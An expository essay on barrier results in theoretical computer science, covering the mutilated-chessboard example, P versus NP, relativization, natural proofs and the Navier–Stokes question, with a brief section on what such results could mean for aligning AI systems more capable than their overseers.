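# Barrier results: proofs that whole families of methods cannot solve a problem, and what they could offer AI alignment

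## What a barrier result is, and the concepts the cases need

A barrier result is a theorem that no proof or method in a stated class can settle a stated problem. The best-known examples come from theoretical computer science, where three concern P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Mathematicians have proved others about the equations of fluid flow and about fast ways of multiplying matrices. These theorems don't answer the questions they concern, but they show researchers which methods cannot answer them. In AI alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, a barrier result would show that some family of techniques must fail on systems more capable than the people checking them.

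### A chessboard with two corners missing

In 1946 the philosopher Max Black asked whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two neighbouring squares, could cover the 62 squares left on an 8×8 chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are cut off. A player could try arrangements for years without proving that the task is impossible, but the colours of the squares show that it is. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so cutting them off leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would have to cover 31 of each, which rules out every arrangement without examining any of them.

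This is an impossibility result, a theorem that no method can reach the goal, however clever the player or fast the computer.

The same board yields a barrier result. Someone who has not thought of the colours might hope to prove that no covering exists using only two facts: the board lacks two of its corners, and 62 squares remain. Both facts are also true of a board that has lost two corners at the ends of the *same* side. But dominoes can cover that board. Three fill the shortened row of six, and four fill each of the seven full rows, which makes 31. Any proof that used only the two facts would apply word for word to the second board, and would show that no covering of it exists. Since a covering does exist, there can be no such proof.

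That theorem rules out one type of argument about Black's board, but it leaves open whether dominoes can cover the board. It does narrow the search for a proof, because a successful proof has to use something that differs between the two boards, such as the colour of the missing corners.

### The four parts of a barrier

Most barrier results have the same four parts as this one. The problem is usually a statement that people want to prove. The excluded class is the family of methods that the theorem rules out, defined by a property that all its members share (here, the use of two facts and no others). The substitute model is an altered version of the problem in which every excluded method still works. The false conclusion is the counterpart of the desired statement in the substitute model, where it is false.

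Together these give a proof by contradiction. Suppose some method in the excluded class proved the desired statement. The method also works in the substitute model, so there it would prove the counterpart. But the counterpart is false, and a valid argument cannot prove something false, so no method in the class proves the original statement. In his survey *P ?= NP*, Aaronson (2017) advises looking for the limits of an approach by asking what else it would prove if it worked.

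The difficult step is usually to show that *every* excluded method carries over to the substitute model. This requires an exact definition of the class, and a phrase like "counting arguments" is too vague to support a theorem. The result is also more useful when the class is broader. In the chessboard example, an argument that uses colour even once is outside the class, so the barrier does not apply to it. Natural proofs, one of the three barriers for P versus NP, has a weaker last part because its conclusion is one that cryptographers firmly believe to be false but nobody has proved false, so the barrier is conditional.

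### P, NP and satisfiability

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the length of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its step count stays below some fixed power of that length, such as the square or the cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes-answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, since the checking algorithm can solve the problem directly without using the proof. The P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are equal, and it was still open in December 2026.

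The standard example is 3SAT, a version of the satisfiability problem. The input is a list of clauses, each joining up to three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. For example, six clauses can together require that at least one of *x*, *y* and *z* is true, that at least one is false, that *x* equals *y*, and that *y* equals *z*. No choice of values meets all four conditions, so the answer is no. 3SAT belongs to NP because a satisfying choice of values is the short proof of a yes answer, which anyone can check by substituting the values into each clause. Finding such a choice looks much harder. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible choices, about 10³⁰.

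Some algorithms are much faster than brute force. Aaronson cites a 1999 randomized algorithm whose running time grows as (4/3)ⁿ for *n* variables, and (4/3)¹⁰⁰ is only about three trillion. The growth is still exponential, but a correct proof of P ≠ NP must be compatible with savings of this size.

A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, without loops, that takes in a fixed number of bits and outputs one bit. Its size is the number of gates. 3SAT is central because circuits can be used to translate every problem in NP into it. For any problem in NP and any input to it, we can build a circuit of polynomial size that imitates the checking algorithm on that input, with the bits of the proof left open. We then give each gate its own variable and write clauses that force the variable to match the gate's output. For a gate that computes *c* as "*a* and *b*", three clauses are enough: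 "*a* or not *c*", "*b* or not *c*", and "*c* or not *a* or not *b*". We also require the last gate's output to be true. The resulting 3SAT formula has a solution exactly when the answer to the original question is yes. This is the Cook–Levin theorem, and it means that a polynomial-time algorithm for 3SAT would give one for every problem in NP. Problems in NP with this property are called NP-complete. Proving that 3SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm would therefore prove P ≠ NP.

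A circuit handles inputs of only one length, so solving a problem for all inputs takes a family of circuits, one for each length. P/poly is the class of problems that some family of polynomial-size circuits solves. It contains all of P, and it also contains problems outside P because the circuits for different lengths need not have anything in common. One example is the question "does the *n*th computer program ever halt?", where *n* is the length of the input. No algorithm answers it for every *n*, but for each length there is a trivial circuit that ignores its input and always gives the right answer, even if no one knows what that answer is.

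Since P lies inside P/poly, a circuit lower bound showing that 3SAT needs circuits of more than polynomial size would also prove P ≠ NP. This is a stronger result than P ≠ NP requires, but Aaronson observes that most techniques people have tried would prove it if they worked. Almost every function of *n* bits needs on the order of 2ⁿ/*n* gates, because there are far more functions than small circuits. This counting argument does not identify any specific hard function, and it gives no information about 3SAT.

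### Why almost everyone expects P ≠ NP

William Gasarch polled mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists in 2002 and 2012 on whether P = NP. In the first poll, 61 respondents said P ≠ NP and 9 said P = NP; in the second, the counts were 126 and 9. Donald Knuth, a prominent computer scientist, is among those who have said they believe P = NP.

The polls are small, and the reasons behind them matter more. Researchers have shown thousands of problems to be NP-complete and thousands of others to be in P. Finding one problem on both lists would prove P = NP, but no one has found one. Some problems on one list are very similar to problems on the other. For formulas with exactly three variables in each clause, a simple polynomial-time algorithm satisfies at least 7/8 of the clauses. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that a polynomial-time algorithm guaranteed to beat 7/8 by any fixed margin would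 imply P = NP, even if it worked only on formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once. If P = NP, it is a strange coincidence that the known algorithms guarantee exactly 7/8 and no more.

Aaronson argues that the failure to find a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems is stronger evidence for P ≠ NP than the failure to prove P ≠ NP is against it. Proofs of impossibility have often taken centuries, so the lack of one is not very surprising. But programmers might have stumbled on a fast algorithm in practice long before anyone could explain why it worked, as happened with linear programming.

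P ≠ NP is hard to prove because problems very close to 3SAT are easy. For example, 2SAT, in which every clause has at most two variables, is in P. Some attempted proofs of P ≠ NP rest on the claim that an algorithm must spend at least one step rejecting each of the 2ⁿ choices of values. That reasoning applies equally to 2SAT, where its conclusion is false. In 2010, Vinay Deolalikar announced a much more sophisticated attempt, which relied on statistical properties of the solutions to random 3SAT formulas. Critics pointed out that random XORSAT, a variant in which each clause is a linear equation in bits, has the same properties and is in P, so they knew the proof contained an error before they had found it. These objections use the same reasoning as a barrier result, with 2SAT or XORSAT as the substitute model, but they rule out only one argument at a time.

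Three formal barriers each rule out a whole class of methods: relativization (which uses oracles, imagined devices that answer one fixed kind of question in a single step), natural proofs and algebrization. *Complexity Barriers as Independence* (Kolokolova, 2016) says a pessimist concludes from them that the questions are intrinsically hard, while an optimist learns which properties a new technique must not have, and so where to look for one. The paper also explains how logicians can restate the barriers. They write axioms for the facts about computation that the excluded methods can use, then show that those axioms neither prove nor refute P ≠ NP. Mathematics may still be able to settle the question. Complexity theorists already have theorems that don't follow from these axioms, so, as Aaronson notes, the weakness lies in certain techniques and not in the foundations of mathematics.

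### The Navier–Stokes question

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treated as a continuous substance. The question was whether an incompressible fluid in three dimensions that starts with a smooth motion stays smooth for all time (global regularity), or whether its velocity can become unbounded within a finite time (blowup). Viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, tends to smooth the motion out, but it was unclear whether it always does so fast enough to prevent blowup. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalized sense, but he left their smoothness open. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, in a form that allowed for either a proof or a disproof of regularity. The answer came in 2026, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a computer-checked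 proof that a fluid initially at rest can blow up under a smooth outside force. That November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved blowup with no outside force, as Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

This problem had a barrier too. A barrier is equally valid whether the target statement is true or false, so it reveals little about which is the case. Terence Tao's averaged equation, a substitute model for Navier–Stokes, had ruled out a family of proofs that Navier–Stokes solutions always stay smooth, and those solutions do not always stay smooth. The barriers for P versus NP, by contrast, rule out families of proofs of a statement that nearly everyone believes is true.

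### Alignment and its hard case

Alignment currently depends a good deal on human judgement. People rate a system's answers, training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely, and testers look for unwanted behaviour. These methods work only as far as the people involved can tell good conduct from bad. The hard case is aligning a system more capable than the people who train and check it. Such a system can produce work that they cannot assess by reading it. As an example from mathematics, the post by Tao also records that Alpöge used an internal AI model to generate an enormous proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that exists only as code in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Mathematicians still have to extract the proof's strategy, but the proof checker can already confirm each step. Alignment has no such checker, because nobody has written down what people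 intend in a form that a program could test. A barrier result for the hard case would need an exact statement of the goal and a defined class of techniques, for instance all those that learn about human intentions only through ratings. It would also need a substitute setting in which the ratings are exactly the same but the system pursues something that nobody intended.

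## Relativization and the oracle argument of 1975

In the early 1970s, diagonalization was complexity theorists' one dependable way of proving that a problem has no fast algorithm. Baker, Gill and Solovay (1975) showed in *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question* that the usual form of this method cannot settle P versus NP. Their theorem was the first of the three barriers.

### Diagonalization

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. This time hierarchy theorem implies that P is strictly smaller than EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. The proof constructs a problem on which every fast program gives at least one wrong answer.

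A procedure D takes as input the text of a program M followed by *n* zeros. It runs M on this same input for up to 2ⁿ steps, rejects if M accepts within that limit, and accepts otherwise. D needs exponential time because it may have to simulate 2ⁿ steps. Suppose that some polynomial-time program M always gave the same answers as D. For a large enough *n*, M finishes within 2ⁿ steps on the input made of its own text and *n* zeros, so D runs M to the end and returns the opposite answer. No polynomial-time program can therefore match D on every input, so the problem D solves is in EXP but not in P.

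The name comes from picturing a table with a row for each program and a column for each program's text. D reverses the entries on the diagonal, which are the programs' answers when given their own text. A finer version of the argument separates much closer time limits, showing for example that some problems can be solved in about *n*¹⁰⁰ steps but not in *n*⁹⁹.

NP lies between P and EXP, since trying every possible short proof takes at most exponential time. Because P and EXP differ, NP must differ from at least one of them, but the theorem doesn't show which. An obvious plan was to look for a similar argument producing a problem in NP but outside P.

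### Proofs that survive an oracle

D uses M as a black box. It runs M and reverses the answer, and the proof doesn't depend on how M reached that answer. The argument is therefore very general, which is easiest to see by adding an oracle.

Alan Turing introduced oracles in 1939. In the version that Baker and colleagues use, an oracle is a set of strings of 0s and 1s. A program writes a string on a special tape and enters a query state. Its next step takes it to a "yes" state if the string is in the set and to a "no" state otherwise. Writing the string takes one step per symbol, but getting the answer takes only one step, however hard the answer would be to compute. The set may be one that no algorithm can compute, and some work on AI debate treats human judgement as an oracle. For an oracle A, Pᴬ and NPᴬ are the counterparts of P and NP in which every program, including the one that checks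 short proofs, has access to A.

Suppose every machine in the hierarchy proof has access to the same oracle A. D must now simulate programs that query A, which it can do by making the same queries and using the answers. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so Pᴬ differs from EXPᴬ for every oracle A. Kolokolova points out that, for the same reason, no oracle lets programs decide everything. An oracle for the halting problem reveals at once whether an ordinary program halts, but diagonalization then produces a new problem that programs with this oracle cannot solve.

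A proof relativizes if it remains valid when every machine in it gains access to the same oracle, whichever oracle that is. This barrier excludes relativizing proofs, which are a broad class. Aaronson explains that a typical proof in complexity theory has one machine simulate another step by step without examining its internal structure, and such a simulation still works when both machines can query the same oracle.

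### An oracle that makes P and NP equal

The oracle used against proofs of P ≠ NP has to be strong enough that short proofs no longer help. Baker and colleagues chose one from PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP because a program can try the possible short proofs one after another, reusing the same memory each time.

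A problem is PSPACE-complete if it belongs to PSPACE and every problem in PSPACE translates into it in polynomial time. The standard example is deciding whether a formula of the form "for every *x* there is a *y* such that for every *z*..." is true. The alternation between "for every" and "there is" resembles two players taking turns in a game, and *Formal Barriers to Proving P ≠ NP* (2019) mentions that deciding who is winning an Othello position, on boards of any size, is also PSPACE-complete.

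Let A be an oracle for any PSPACE-complete problem. Then

PSPACE ⊆ Pᴬ ⊆ NPᴬ ⊆ NPSPACE = PSPACE,

where ⊆ means "is contained in" and NPSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve with polynomial memory if it may also guess. The links hold for these reasons:

- PSPACE ⊆ Pᴬ: a program translates its input into a question for A, which takes polynomial time, and makes one query.
- Pᴬ ⊆ NPᴬ: a checker that can solve the problem directly has no need of the short proof.
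- NPᴬ ⊆ NPSPACE: a machine guesses the short proof and runs the checker on it. Where the checker would query A, the machine works out the answer itself. The query is only polynomially long and A's problem is in PSPACE, so polynomial memory is enough.
- NPSPACE = PSPACE: Walter Savitch proved in 1970 that an ordinary machine can do without guessing if it has the square of the memory, and the square of a polynomial is still a polynomial.

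The chain starts and ends with the same class, so all the classes in it are equal, including Pᴬ and NPᴬ. A relativizing proof of P ≠ NP would also prove that Pᴬ ≠ NPᴬ, which is false, so no such proof exists.

The paper also builds an oracle of this type directly. The oracle contains the triple (*i*, *x*, *n* zeros) exactly when the *i*th guessing machine, using this same oracle, accepts *x* in fewer than *n* steps. The definition refers to the oracle itself, but it is consistent because a machine cannot write a query of *n* symbols in fewer than *n* steps. Whether a triple belongs to the oracle therefore depends only on shorter strings, and the set can be filled in from the shortest strings upwards. Albert Meyer and Michael Fischer found this result independently, as did H. B. Hunt.

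### An oracle that separates them

For the other direction, Baker and colleagues needed an oracle B and a question about B that is hard to answer but easy to check. They chose the question of whether B contains any string of a given length. Formally, L(B) is the set of all strings *x* such that B contains a string of the same length as *x*. This problem is in NPᴮ for every B, because a string in B of the right length is a short proof that can be checked with one query.

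The remaining step is to choose B so that no polynomial-time program solves L(B). The construction goes through a list of all polynomial-time programs with oracle access and makes each one fail on some input. At each stage, B contains only the finitely many strings that earlier stages added.

On an input of length 20, a program that runs for at most *n*³ steps can make at most 20³ = 8,000 queries, but there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 strings of that length. The construction runs the program on the input of 20 zeros, using B as built so far. Accepting means that B contains a string of length 20, so if the program accepts, the construction adds none. If the program rejects, the construction adds the first string of length 20 that the program did not query, of which there are at least 1,040,576. Adding this string does not change the program's run, because the program did not query it. The program's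 answer is therefore wrong in both cases.

The strings must be long enough that the program cannot query them all. A program that runs for *n*³ steps has 729 steps at length 9, so it might query all 512 strings. At length 10 it has only 1,000 steps for 1,024 strings. Faster-growing polynomials require longer strings, but 2ⁿ eventually exceeds every polynomial. A program that runs for *n*¹⁰⁰ steps has 10³⁰⁰ steps at length 1,000, where there are more than 10³⁰¹ strings.

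To keep later stages from undoing this work, the construction moves on to lengths greater than 2ⁿ after using length *n*. The earlier program ran for fewer than 2ⁿ steps and could not write a query that long, so nothing added later affects its run. Once the construction has gone through the whole list, every polynomial-time program gives a wrong answer about L(B) on some input. Hence Pᴮ ≠ NPᴮ, and no relativizing proof can show that P = NP.

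### What the two oracles rule out

Together the oracles show that no relativizing proof can settle P versus NP in either direction. This result is unconditional, since Pᴬ = NPᴬ and Pᴮ ≠ NPᴮ are both theorems. Researchers can also test a proposed proof of P ≠ NP by attaching A to every machine in it and looking for a step that fails. If every step still holds, the proof contains an error.

Baker and colleagues thought it unlikely that ordinary diagonalization would produce a problem that is in NP but not in P. They also doubted that anyone would find a general method for simulating guessing machines in polynomial time, since such a method should work with oracles too. They expected more from studying natural, specific problems than from general constructions.

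The same paper considers whether NP is closed under complement, meaning that the no-answers to every problem in NP have short proofs too. It gives one oracle for which P and NP differ but NP is closed under complement, and another for which NP is not closed, so relativizing proofs cannot settle this question either. Over the next two decades, researchers found conflicting oracles for most of the field's open problems. Christopher Wilson constructed an oracle relative to which even NEXP, the much larger exponential-time counterpart of NP, has polynomial-size circuits. Proving that NEXP lacks such circuits therefore requires techniques that do not relativize.

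### The random oracle hypothesis

Baker and colleagues designed both oracles for a purpose, so their results don't show what happens with an oracle chosen at random. In 1981 Charles Bennett and John Gill studied this case, in which a coin toss decides whether each string belongs to the oracle set. They proved that P and NP differ relative to such an oracle with probability 1.

Aaronson gives a simple problem that shows why. The task is to decide whether the oracle's first 2ⁿ answers, read as a row of bits, contain *n* consecutive ones. For *n* = 20, the program looks for 20 consecutive ones among about a million random bits. The position of such a run is a short proof that takes 20 queries to check. Without it, a program can do little but search the row.

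Bennett and Gill proposed that whatever holds for almost all oracles also holds when there is no oracle. This became known as the random oracle hypothesis. If it were correct, P ≠ NP would follow from what they had already proved. It looked plausible because a random set has no special structure to favour one class over another, and most of the results agreed with what complexity theorists believed.

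Stuart Kurtz published a counterexample in 1983, but it seemed artificial. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) gave a more natural one. It concerns IP, the class of problems for which a powerful but untrusted prover can convince a randomized polynomial-time checker that the answer is yes. Adi Shamir had proved that IP = PSPACE, one of the first non-relativizing theorems to attract wide attention. Chang and colleagues showed that IP and PSPACE differ for almost all oracles.

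Their test problem is to decide whether the oracle contains an odd number of strings of length *n*. A machine with polynomial memory can query every string in turn and keep track of whether the count is odd. An IP checker has time for only a few queries. Adding or removing one string that the checker is unlikely to query changes the correct answer but barely changes the checker's probability of accepting, so the checker must be wrong for many oracles. The paper proves that, once *n* is large, any given checker is right about length *n* for at most two thirds of the possible choices of strings. The probability that it is right for every one of infinitely many suitable lengths is therefore zero.

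Many complexity theorists still believed some version of the hypothesis after these counterexamples. Fortnow, in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, argues that nobody should ever have believed it. A random oracle contains a great deal of information and is fixed before anyone chooses the problem, so Bennett and Gill could choose a problem whose answer can be found in that information by guessing but not by a fast program. Having no oracle is like having an empty one, which contains no information, so results about random oracles give no reason to expect the same results without an oracle.

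Strassle and Subercaseaux (November 2026) gave a further counterexample in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*. They proved that an ordinary machine can simulate *t* steps of a guessing machine in 2^O(*t*/√log *t*) steps, where O(...) allows for a constant factor. Trying every sequence of guesses, the obvious method, takes 2^O(*t*) steps. This saving is impossible with a random oracle, because a guessing machine can write down a string and check it with one query, while an ordinary machine must search through exponentially many strings.

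The proof builds on algorithms for 3SAT that OpenAI and Anthropic published in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the exponent in the running time for 3SAT must grow in proportion to the number of variables. The new running times still grow faster than any polynomial, so they are compatible with P ≠ NP. The algorithms have no practical use at present. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

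Strassle and Subercaseaux divided the guessing machine's run into short periods and its tapes into blocks, so that each tape head moves to a different block only at the end of a period. They tried every possible pattern of moves between blocks, and for each pattern they wrote one set of constraints, with a small circuit to check each period. Translating the machine into one 3SAT formula would not have worked, because the best known translation of *t* steps produces about *t* log *t* variables, which would make the new algorithm slower than trying every guess. Their method depends on the way real machines work, with heads that move one cell at a time.

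### Do oracle results mislead?

Some complexity theorists object that real computations can be inspected in ways that oracle computations can't, so oracle results may give a false picture of what is provable. Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues make this objection in *Relativization*. They call an ordinary machine's computation "coherent" because each step depends only on a finite table of rules and the symbols under the machine's heads. An oracle destroys this property, because a single step can depend on the whole of a long query. The Cook–Levin theorem uses coherence to turn a computation into short clauses, one gate at a time, but there may be no short set of clauses that describes an oracle's answers.

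They also object to how oracles like B separate P from NP. A polynomial-time program makes polynomially many queries, but a checker's queries across all possible short proofs can cover exponentially many strings. The separation may reflect this difference in access rather than a difference in computing power. Ronald Book, Timothy Long and Alan Selman studied guessing machines that may make only polynomially many queries in total across all their possible runs. Under that restriction, an oracle separating P from NP would prove P ≠ NP outright. Baker and colleagues had noted that their proofs fail if a machine has to read the oracle's contents from a tape.

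Hartmanis and colleagues also found that the barrier was weaker than people thought. In 1984 John Hopcroft wrote that nobody had yet solved a problem with conflicting relativizations, and that most people took this to mean such problems were beyond current mathematics. But Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant had already solved one in 1977, when they proved that a given amount of memory is strictly more useful than the same amount of time. Hartmanis and colleagues showed this by constructing an oracle for which the result is false. The 1977 proof combines diagonalization with a simulation that does not relativize, so the 1975 theorem rules out diagonalization only when every other step in the proof relativizes too.

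Fortnow replies that oracle results classify proof techniques and were never predictions. If a statement is false relative to some oracle, every proof of it must use a step that fails for that oracle. He accepts that the details of how a program accesses the oracle matter. For example, any program slower than linear time can be made faster by a constant factor by packing several symbols into each cell of its tape. This basic theorem fails with an oracle only because the usual rules don't allow a program to compress its queries, and Fortnow does not think one can learn much about the original theorem from such a failure.

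He also describes how researchers have used oracle results to choose what to work on. Richard Beigel, Nick Reingold and Daniel Spielman worked on a question about randomized computation partly because nobody had found an oracle that ruled out a relativizing proof, and they found such a proof. When Noam Nisan discovered an interactive proof that contradicted a known oracle result, others examined it to find which step did not relativize, and what they learned led to IP = PSPACE.

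Both sides accept the 1975 theorem, and neither treats oracles as evidence about whether P equals NP. They disagree about how much a conflicting pair of oracles should discourage people from attempting a problem. Fortnow stressed that almost every result in the field since 1975 had relativized, apart from work on interactive proofs. That supports using oracles as a guide to which problems are hard for existing methods. The list of exceptions has grown since then. The division into blocks that Strassle and Subercaseaux used comes from the 1977 paper.

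*Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025), another recent exception, proved that a machine can simulate *t* steps of computation using only √*t* memory, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem does not relativize in general, but it still holds with any oracle if no query is much longer than √*t*, because each query then fits inside one block of the tape.

Complexity theorists have also adapted the oracle test to account for newer methods. *The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems* (2026) describes a hypothesis of Hirahara, Lu and Ren that everything current techniques can prove holds relative to every oracle in PSPACE. IP = PSPACE passes this test, although it fails relative to some other oracles. P ≠ NP does not pass, because the oracle A of 1975, relative to which P = NP, is in PSPACE. If the hypothesis is right, current techniques still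 cannot prove that P and NP differ.

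## Natural proofs: why the usual circuit arguments would break cryptography

After 1975, many complexity theorists turned from machines to circuits. A proof about circuits can examine the gates layer by layer, so the oracle barrier did not seem to apply. A proof that 3SAT has no polynomial-size circuits would still give P ≠ NP. In the 1980s this approach worked well for restricted kinds of circuit. *Natural Proofs* (Razborov and Rudich, 1999; first presented in 1994) then showed that the proofs shared a pattern, and that a proof with the same pattern for general circuits would break pseudorandom generators that cryptographers believe are secure.

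### The parity lower bound

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. A program can compute parity by reading the bits in turn and keeping one bit of memory, but it is very hard to compute with shallow circuits. AC⁰ is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve when their depth (the number of gates on the longest path from input to output) stays below a fixed limit. The AND and OR gates in these circuits may take any number of inputs.

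The difficulty already appears in a two-layer circuit, where an OR gate combines the outputs of AND gates. Each AND gate has to depend on all *n* inputs, because flipping an input it didn't depend on would change the parity but not the gate's output. Such a gate outputs 1 for only one input string. Half of the 2ⁿ strings have odd parity, so the circuit needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ AND gates, which is more than 500 million for 30 inputs.

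Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved in the early 1980s that parity is outside AC⁰, and Miklós Ajtai did so independently. They used random restrictions, which fix most of the inputs at random and leave the rest free. An AND gate outputs 0 if any of its inputs is 0, so a gate with many inputs rarely survives. If a restriction fixes half of the variables, a gate with 20 inputs avoids being forced to 0 with probability (3/4)²⁰, about 0.3%. Because the surviving gates have few inputs, the bottom two layers can be rewritten so that one of them merges with the layer above. Each round reduces the depth by one, until the circuit's output is constant while some variables are still free. Parity is never constant while any variable is free, so the circuit did not compute parity. Andrew Yao and Johan Håstad strengthened the bound, and Håstad's version shows that a circuit of depth *d*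 needs at least 2^(c·n^(1/(d−1))) gates for some constant *c* > 0.

### A property of truth tables

This proof uses one fact about parity, which is that it never becomes constant under a restriction that leaves a certain number of variables free. Many other functions, including some with three inputs, have the same property.

The truth table of a function lists its outputs for all possible inputs. A function of three input bits has a table of 8 bits, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. With the inputs listed in the order 000, 001, 010 and so on, parity has the table 01101001. Fixing one input leaves four of the eight entries. None of the six ways to do this leaves four equal entries, so parity has the property with two free variables. The majority function, 00010111, has it too. The AND of the three inputs, 00000001, lacks it, because setting the first input to 0 leaves 0000.

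The property holds for 136 of the 256 functions, or 53%. The share rises quickly with more inputs. With ten inputs, five of them left free, there are 8,064 restrictions, and each makes a random function constant with probability 2⁻³¹, so fewer than four functions in a million lack the property.

The parity proof thus also defines a test on truth tables that every AC⁰ function fails once *n* is large, and that almost every function passes. A program can run this test in time polynomial in the length of the table by going through all the restrictions.

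### Constructive, large and useful

Razborov and Rudich turned these observations into a definition. Write *N* = 2ⁿ for the length of a truth table. A property of functions is natural, and useful against P/poly, if it meets these conditions:

- Constructivity: an algorithm that reads the truth table can decide whether the function has the property in time polynomial in *N*, which is 2^O(*n*).
- Largeness: at least a fraction 2^(−O(*n*)) of all functions have the property, which means at least 1/*N*ᶜ for some constant *c*.
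- Usefulness: any sequence of functions with the property needs circuits of more than polynomial size.

The first two thresholds are loose. A function of 20 inputs has a table of about a million bits, and an algorithm that takes *N*², or a trillion, steps still counts as constructive. For ten inputs, a property could still count as large even if only one function in a million has it. A proof can also qualify if it uses a more complicated property, provided that property contains a smaller one that is constructive and large.

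That allowance matters for some proofs, such as Roman Smolensky's 1987 proof that parity has no small constant-depth circuits even with extra gates that count modulo 3. Smolensky showed that such circuits agree with low-degree polynomials on most inputs, while parity does not. Razborov and Rudich did not know an efficient way to check whether a function has such an approximation, so they replaced this condition with one on the rank of a matrix, which a program can quickly compute from the truth table. They also proved that for every function *f*, either *f* or the exclusive-or of *f* with parity meets the new condition. This pairs up all the functions, so at least half of them meet it.

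All the lower-bound proofs they surveyed for circuits with NOT gates turned out to be natural. Part of the reason is that largeness is hard to avoid. Many proofs assign each function a measure of complexity that is at most 1 for a single variable or its negation. Combining two functions with AND or OR gives a function whose measure is at most the sum of theirs. Suppose that such a measure gives the value *t* to some function *f*. For any function *g*,

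*f* = (*g* AND (NOT *g* XOR *f*)) OR (NOT *g* AND (*g* XOR *f*)).

If *g* is random, each of the four functions on the right is also random, though they depend on each other. If more than three quarters of all functions had a measure below *t*/4, some choice of *g* would put all four below *t*/4, and the measure of *f* would be less than *t*. So at least a quarter of all functions have a measure of *t*/4 or more, which means that a measure of this kind cannot be large for only one hard function.

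Razborov and Rudich had only empirical support for constructivity. They noted that mathematicians rarely work with function properties that take longer than 2^O(*n*) time to check.

### How a natural property breaks a generator

A pseudorandom generator *G* stretches a random seed of *k* bits into 2*k* bits that look random. Its hardness is the smallest number *S* for which some circuit of at most *S* gates can distinguish *G*'s output from truly random bits, meaning that the circuit's probabilities of accepting the two differ by at least 1/*S*.

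Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali had shown how to build pseudorandom functions from such a generator. They put a random seed *x* at the root of a binary tree, applied *G* to it, and put the first half of the result at the left child and the second half at the right child. Repeating this at each new node for *n* levels produces 2ⁿ leaves. An *n*-bit input *y* gives a path down the tree, with 0 for left and 1 for right, and *f*ₓ(*y*) is the first bit of the string at the leaf it reaches. For *n* = 3, the eight leaves give an 8-bit truth table.

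Razborov and Rudich set *n* = *k*^ε for a small ε > 0. With ε = 1/2, for example, a seed of 10,000 bits gives a function of 100 inputs. Computing one value takes *n* applications of *G*, so each *f*ₓ has a circuit of size polynomial in *k*, and therefore in *n*.

Suppose a natural property useful against P/poly exists. Every *f*ₓ has small circuits, so usefulness means that no *f*ₓ has the property once *n* is large enough. Largeness means that a truly random function has the property with probability at least 2^(−*cn*) for some constant *c*. Constructivity means that a circuit with 2^O(*n*) gates can check for it. Checking for the property therefore distinguishes these pseudorandom functions from random ones.

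*Formal Barriers to Proving P ≠ NP* explains in detail how to turn this into a test of *G* itself. The procedure starts with the tree that *G* generated and goes through its 2ⁿ − 1 internal nodes from the root downwards. At each node, it replaces the strings at the two children with fresh random strings and recomputes everything below them. The first tree gives a pseudorandom function and the last gives a truly random one. The probability of passing the test rises by at least 2^(−*cn*) from the first tree to the last, so at least one step must raise it by at least 2^(−(*c*+1)*n*). For *n* = 3 there are seven steps, and at least one of them accounts for a seventh or more of the total rise.

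That step changes only the source of the two children's strings, from the output of *G* on a random seed to 2*k* random bits. To test an unknown string of 2*k* bits, we can place its two halves at these children, fill in the rest of the tree and check the resulting truth table for the property. The test uses 2^O(*n*) = 2^O(*k*^ε) gates. Since ε can be as small as we like, *G* has hardness at most 2^(*k*^o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as *k* grows.

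This argument applies to every generator that polynomial-size circuits can compute. If at least one of them has hardness at least 2^(*k*^ε) for some fixed ε > 0, no natural property is useful against P/poly, so no natural proof can show that 3SAT lacks polynomial-size circuits. Pseudorandom functions are the substitute model here. They have small circuits, but a natural argument cannot separate them from random functions without breaking the generator.

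### What the theorem assumes

The assumption is that some generator computable by polynomial-size circuits has hardness 2^(*k*^ε) for some ε > 0. Much of cryptography needs only the weaker assumption that breaking the generator takes more than polynomial effort. Razborov and Rudich's example was a generator based on discrete logarithms, which researchers believed had hardness about 2^(*k*^(1/3)).

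An unconditional version of the theorem would be very hard to prove, because it would imply P ≠ NP. If P = NP, a program can decide in time polynomial in *N* whether a truth table has a circuit of at most *n*^(log *n*) gates, since a circuit of that size is a short proof that the answer is yes. Having no such circuit would then be a natural property, because it would be constructive as well as large, by the counting argument, and useful, by definition.

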